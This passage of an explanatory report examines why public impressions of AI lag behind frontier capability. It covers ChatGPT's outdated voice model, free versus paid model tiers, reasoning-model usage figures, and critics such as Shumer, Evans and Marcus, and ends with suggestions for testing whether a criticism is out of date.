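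In November 2025, in remarks collected by Willison, Karpathy named three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start again, it must be practical to make many attempts, and a program must be able to score each one. These conditions help explain why, of the tasks Ajeya Cotra set for 2026, AI had solved the Olympiad problem by August but had not organised the wedding. A model can't practise by organising thousands of weddings, even though it is easy to check whether each one took place.

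The training method is crude even where it works. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive only a single pass or fail at the end. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI discussed in October 2025. Training reinforces the wrong steps in a successful attempt along with the right ones. The method succeeds in programming and mathematics partly because the model can make so many attempts that these errors tend to average out.

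Karpathy also thinks developers assign more of their staff to improving programming agents because companies pay well for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a universal verifier, which would have extended this kind of training to every field. Nothing concrete had come of it by the time of Karpathy's post, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

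Part of the difference between fields may reflect how hard progress is to measure. Answers that a program can't score for training are also hard to score for a benchmark, so slow progress in giving advice would be difficult to tell apart from unmeasured progress. OpenAI said in May 2026 that its new default model gave clearer and more accurate everyday answers, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI was describing its own product.

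Ordinary users have also been moving away from the tasks where Karpathy sees the largest gains. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI sampled 100,000 conversations and found that the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Some of that fall may come from workers switching to employer-paid accounts, which the sample excludes.

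### A voice feature two years behind

ChatGPT's voice feature is the clearest example of a current product that uses an old model. On 10 April 2026 Willison pointed out that many people assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but it was much older and weaker than the models behind ChatGPT's text chat. According to the voice model's own output, its training data ended in April 2024, so Willison concluded that it belonged to the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

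Someone who tapped the voice button that day therefore got a first-hand impression of AI from about two years earlier. The exact age is uncertain because models can be wrong about their own training cutoffs, and developers release a model some time after its training data end. By the same rough estimate used for GPT-4o in the Oxford medical study, the voice model was at least 26 points behind the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

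The design of ChatGPT's voice feature probably contributed to the delay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the first version chained three models. One transcribed speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. This was slow, but OpenAI could in principle improve the answers by replacing only the language model. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within a single model, which made conversations smoother but meant the answers could be only as good as that model.

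On 8 July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, which keeps the conversation going while a separate model works on harder questions. At launch that model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI promised to keep updating it. GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Free users got a smaller version of GPT-Live by default.

Willison (2026) tried GPT-Live before its release and was impressed. He had mostly stopped using the old voice feature because its model was so weak. Anyone else who gave up on it in the spring and never went back would still have thought it was weak in the autumn, months after OpenAI had replaced the model. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use features such as voice and dictation, but they may not all have heard the old model, since dictation only turns speech into a written message.

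### What people use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman published the share of users who relied on reasoning models on a given day. It rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the old model menu to switch from GPT-4o to something better.

Even after the increase, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day. If nine in ten users were on the free plan and the rest behaved like Plus subscribers, about 9% of all users used one on a typical day. The figures cover only the first days after the launch, when many people were trying the new model. Altman expected use of reasoning models to keep growing and, according to Dataconomy (2025), gave this as a reason for raising the limits on them.

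OpenAI later moved free users to GPT-5.2 Instant and stopped automatically switching some of their questions to a reasoning model, according to a Wired report cited in Somatirtha's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*. Free users could still ask for reasoning, but hardly anyone had done so before August 2025.

Paying users also differ greatly from one another. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) compares Plus subscribers by how much reasoning ChatGPT does for them. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and almost three times as much per message. Power users therefore seem to send more than twice as many messages and to ask harder questions. OpenAI's average employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber.

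Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for large companies) at least once a month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some may not have needed these features. The amount of reasoning also doesn't measure benefit, because a model can reason at length and still get the answer wrong. OpenAI published the comparison in a document that promotes its services to governments, so it had a reason to make the gap look large and worth closing.

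The gap between companies seems to be growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026) reports that the tenth of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output in June. Agents produce a lot of text as they work, so a firm that switches from chat to agents will move far up this scale even if its staff get little more done. In an earlier edition, the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap between leading and typical firms.

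People use more of ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, users sent 50% more messages a day after six months than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of kinds of task someone has ever tried can only go up, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds.

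### Whether free models are a year behind

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening*. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to Covid, and argued that almost all work done on a computer was exposed to disruption. He also claimed that free AI tools were more than a year behind paid ones, and that judging AI by free ChatGPT was therefore "like evaluating smartphones by using a flip phone". The essay had 65 million views within two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*.

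Shumer's description of free ChatGPT's text chat was out of date. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026) reports that free users had GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026. GPT-5.2 had come out in December 2025, so the default model was about two months old. Free users who reached their limit got a smaller model from the GPT-5 generation, which was at most six months old. His description would have been much closer to the truth in July 2025, when the default was GPT-4o, then 14 months old.

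Free users have not waited long for later generations either:

| Generation | First release | Default in free text chats | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | less than 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | week of 6 August 2026 | about 4 weeks |
| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 5 weeks |

But models of the same generation can differ a lot. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which balances speed and power; and Luna, which OpenAI designed for speed. Free users got none of them in ordinary chats until August, when they got Luna, the smallest, while Sol remained paid-only. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show a similar split for GPT-6, with Luna for free users, Sol for most paying users and Astra for those who choose the strongest reasoning option.

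Shumer could therefore still be right about capability. GPT-5.2 Instant was built to answer quickly, and a two-month-old model that does little reasoning could perform like a leading model from more than a year earlier. For his claim to hold, GPT-5.2 Instant would have to score no higher than about 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score o1 reached in December 2024. A score for GPT-5.2 with full reasoning can't settle this, because free users did not get that setting by default.

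He was right about voice, where both free and paying users had a model from 2024. He would also have been right about many people's impressions, because an impression is as old as the model was when the person used it, plus the time since then. Someone who tried free ChatGPT in April 2025 used GPT-4o when it was 11 months old. If they still relied on that experience a year later, their picture of AI was 23 months old, about the same as that of someone who had just used the voice feature.

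In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and added a Think button for harder questions (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Separate limits still apply to file uploads, image generation, voice and data analysis. Free users also get limited access to Codex and to Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). In September OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan, along with agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra and use their own cloud computers to work on a user's projects between conversations.

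Free users can have trouble finding out which model they are using. In late November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still named GPT-5.6 Luna, although the release notes had announced the move to GPT-6 Luna seven weeks earlier. That week, MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's chat tab.

### When the critics have a point

A chatbot that tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash has made a real mistake, and the existence of a better model that the person can't afford doesn't change that. Most people reasonably judge the product they have, and a free user who says "ChatGPT gets this wrong" may well be right about that product. But it is a mistake to conclude that "AI can't do this", just as a programmer can be wrong to assume that an agent that is excellent at code will be excellent at everything.

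The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, has a sharper objection. He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no idea what to use it for on a normal day. OpenAI's talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them seems to him like a way to avoid admitting that the company doesn't have a clear market for its product. The Decoder likewise described the claim that users are the bottleneck as the industry's narrative for 2026. OpenAI's figures on unused features fit both explanations equally well, since people may ignore a feature because they don't know about it or because they tried it and found it useless.

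Experts with access to the best models disagree too. In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He had found programming agents unhelpful on one of his own projects. In February 2026 he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A sceptic who quoted the October interview in April would have been citing a leading expert's outdated view of programming agents. But in October Karpathy meant agents that could replace an employee and learn on the job, which is a far higher standard than writing good code, so he had not reversed his whole position.

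Gary Marcus also follows the field closely, and his criticism can be wrong for reasons unrelated to old models. In an opinion piece in autumn 2025, he cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that tried AI pilots saw little or no return. The newsletter Understanding AI checked the study and found that the 95% referred to custom tools for businesses. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. Understanding AI predicts that companies will need years to reorganise around AI, much as factories did with the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but was not common in factories until the 1920s. On that view, a company could have the newest model and still see little benefit.

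Heavy users have their own biases. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, Karpathy said on a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents. In his April post, he called the excitement of people like himself "AI psychosis". The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Axios also cites an Anthropic report that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. They may have improved with practice, but people for whom AI works well are also more likely to keep using it. Shumer sells an AI product. Fortune published a reply to him, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), whose headline added that this was the only thing he got right.

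Axios also describes a third group, which it calls resisters, who understand AI but reject it. Someone can know what the best models can do and still object to their effect on jobs or to new data centres, and giving that person a better model would not answer the objection.

### How to tell an outdated impression from sound criticism

Critics who report a failure can make it checkable by including the details in the VERSIO-AI checklist for researchers, especially the model and the date. Others can then try the same kind of question on the current free product and the best public model. If both now succeed, the criticism is out of date. If only the best model succeeds, the criticism is right about the free product but not about AI in general. If both fail, it is also right about the frontier.

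The tester should use new questions, because a developer may have corrected the model's answers to well-known ones or trained it on discussions of them. A single correct answer is also weak evidence. A model that fails 10% of such questions still has a 35% chance of answering ten in a row correctly. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, a tester would need 29 correct answers in a row.

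Surveys with the right question could show how common outdated impressions are. In 2025, AI forecasters misjudged the responses to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, but that question measures concern, not beliefs about capability. The LEAP survey's spring 2026 question about time horizons came closer to measuring those beliefs, and the public was hardly more sceptical than the experts. But both groups were forecasting a specific number, and someone can sensibly forecast a test score without knowing what the best agents do in practice.

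A more useful survey would describe a task, such as fixing a bug in a large program or planning a family's budget, and ask whether the best AI available today can do it without help. It would also ask which AI product the respondent last used and when. If people whose experience was out of date were more likely to say that AI can't do tasks that current models do reliably, that would support Karpathy's first explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who are already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to pay for new models.

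An experiment could avoid that problem by giving a random half of a group of free users a paid agent for a month. The group should include programmers and people in other jobs, and the experiment should measure how well and how quickly they work as well as how impressed they are. If everyone with the agent became more impressed, that would suggest that access explains most of the disagreement. If only the programmers did, uneven progress would be the better explanation. Access may matter outside programming too. After his post, Karpathy passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, drew so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents.
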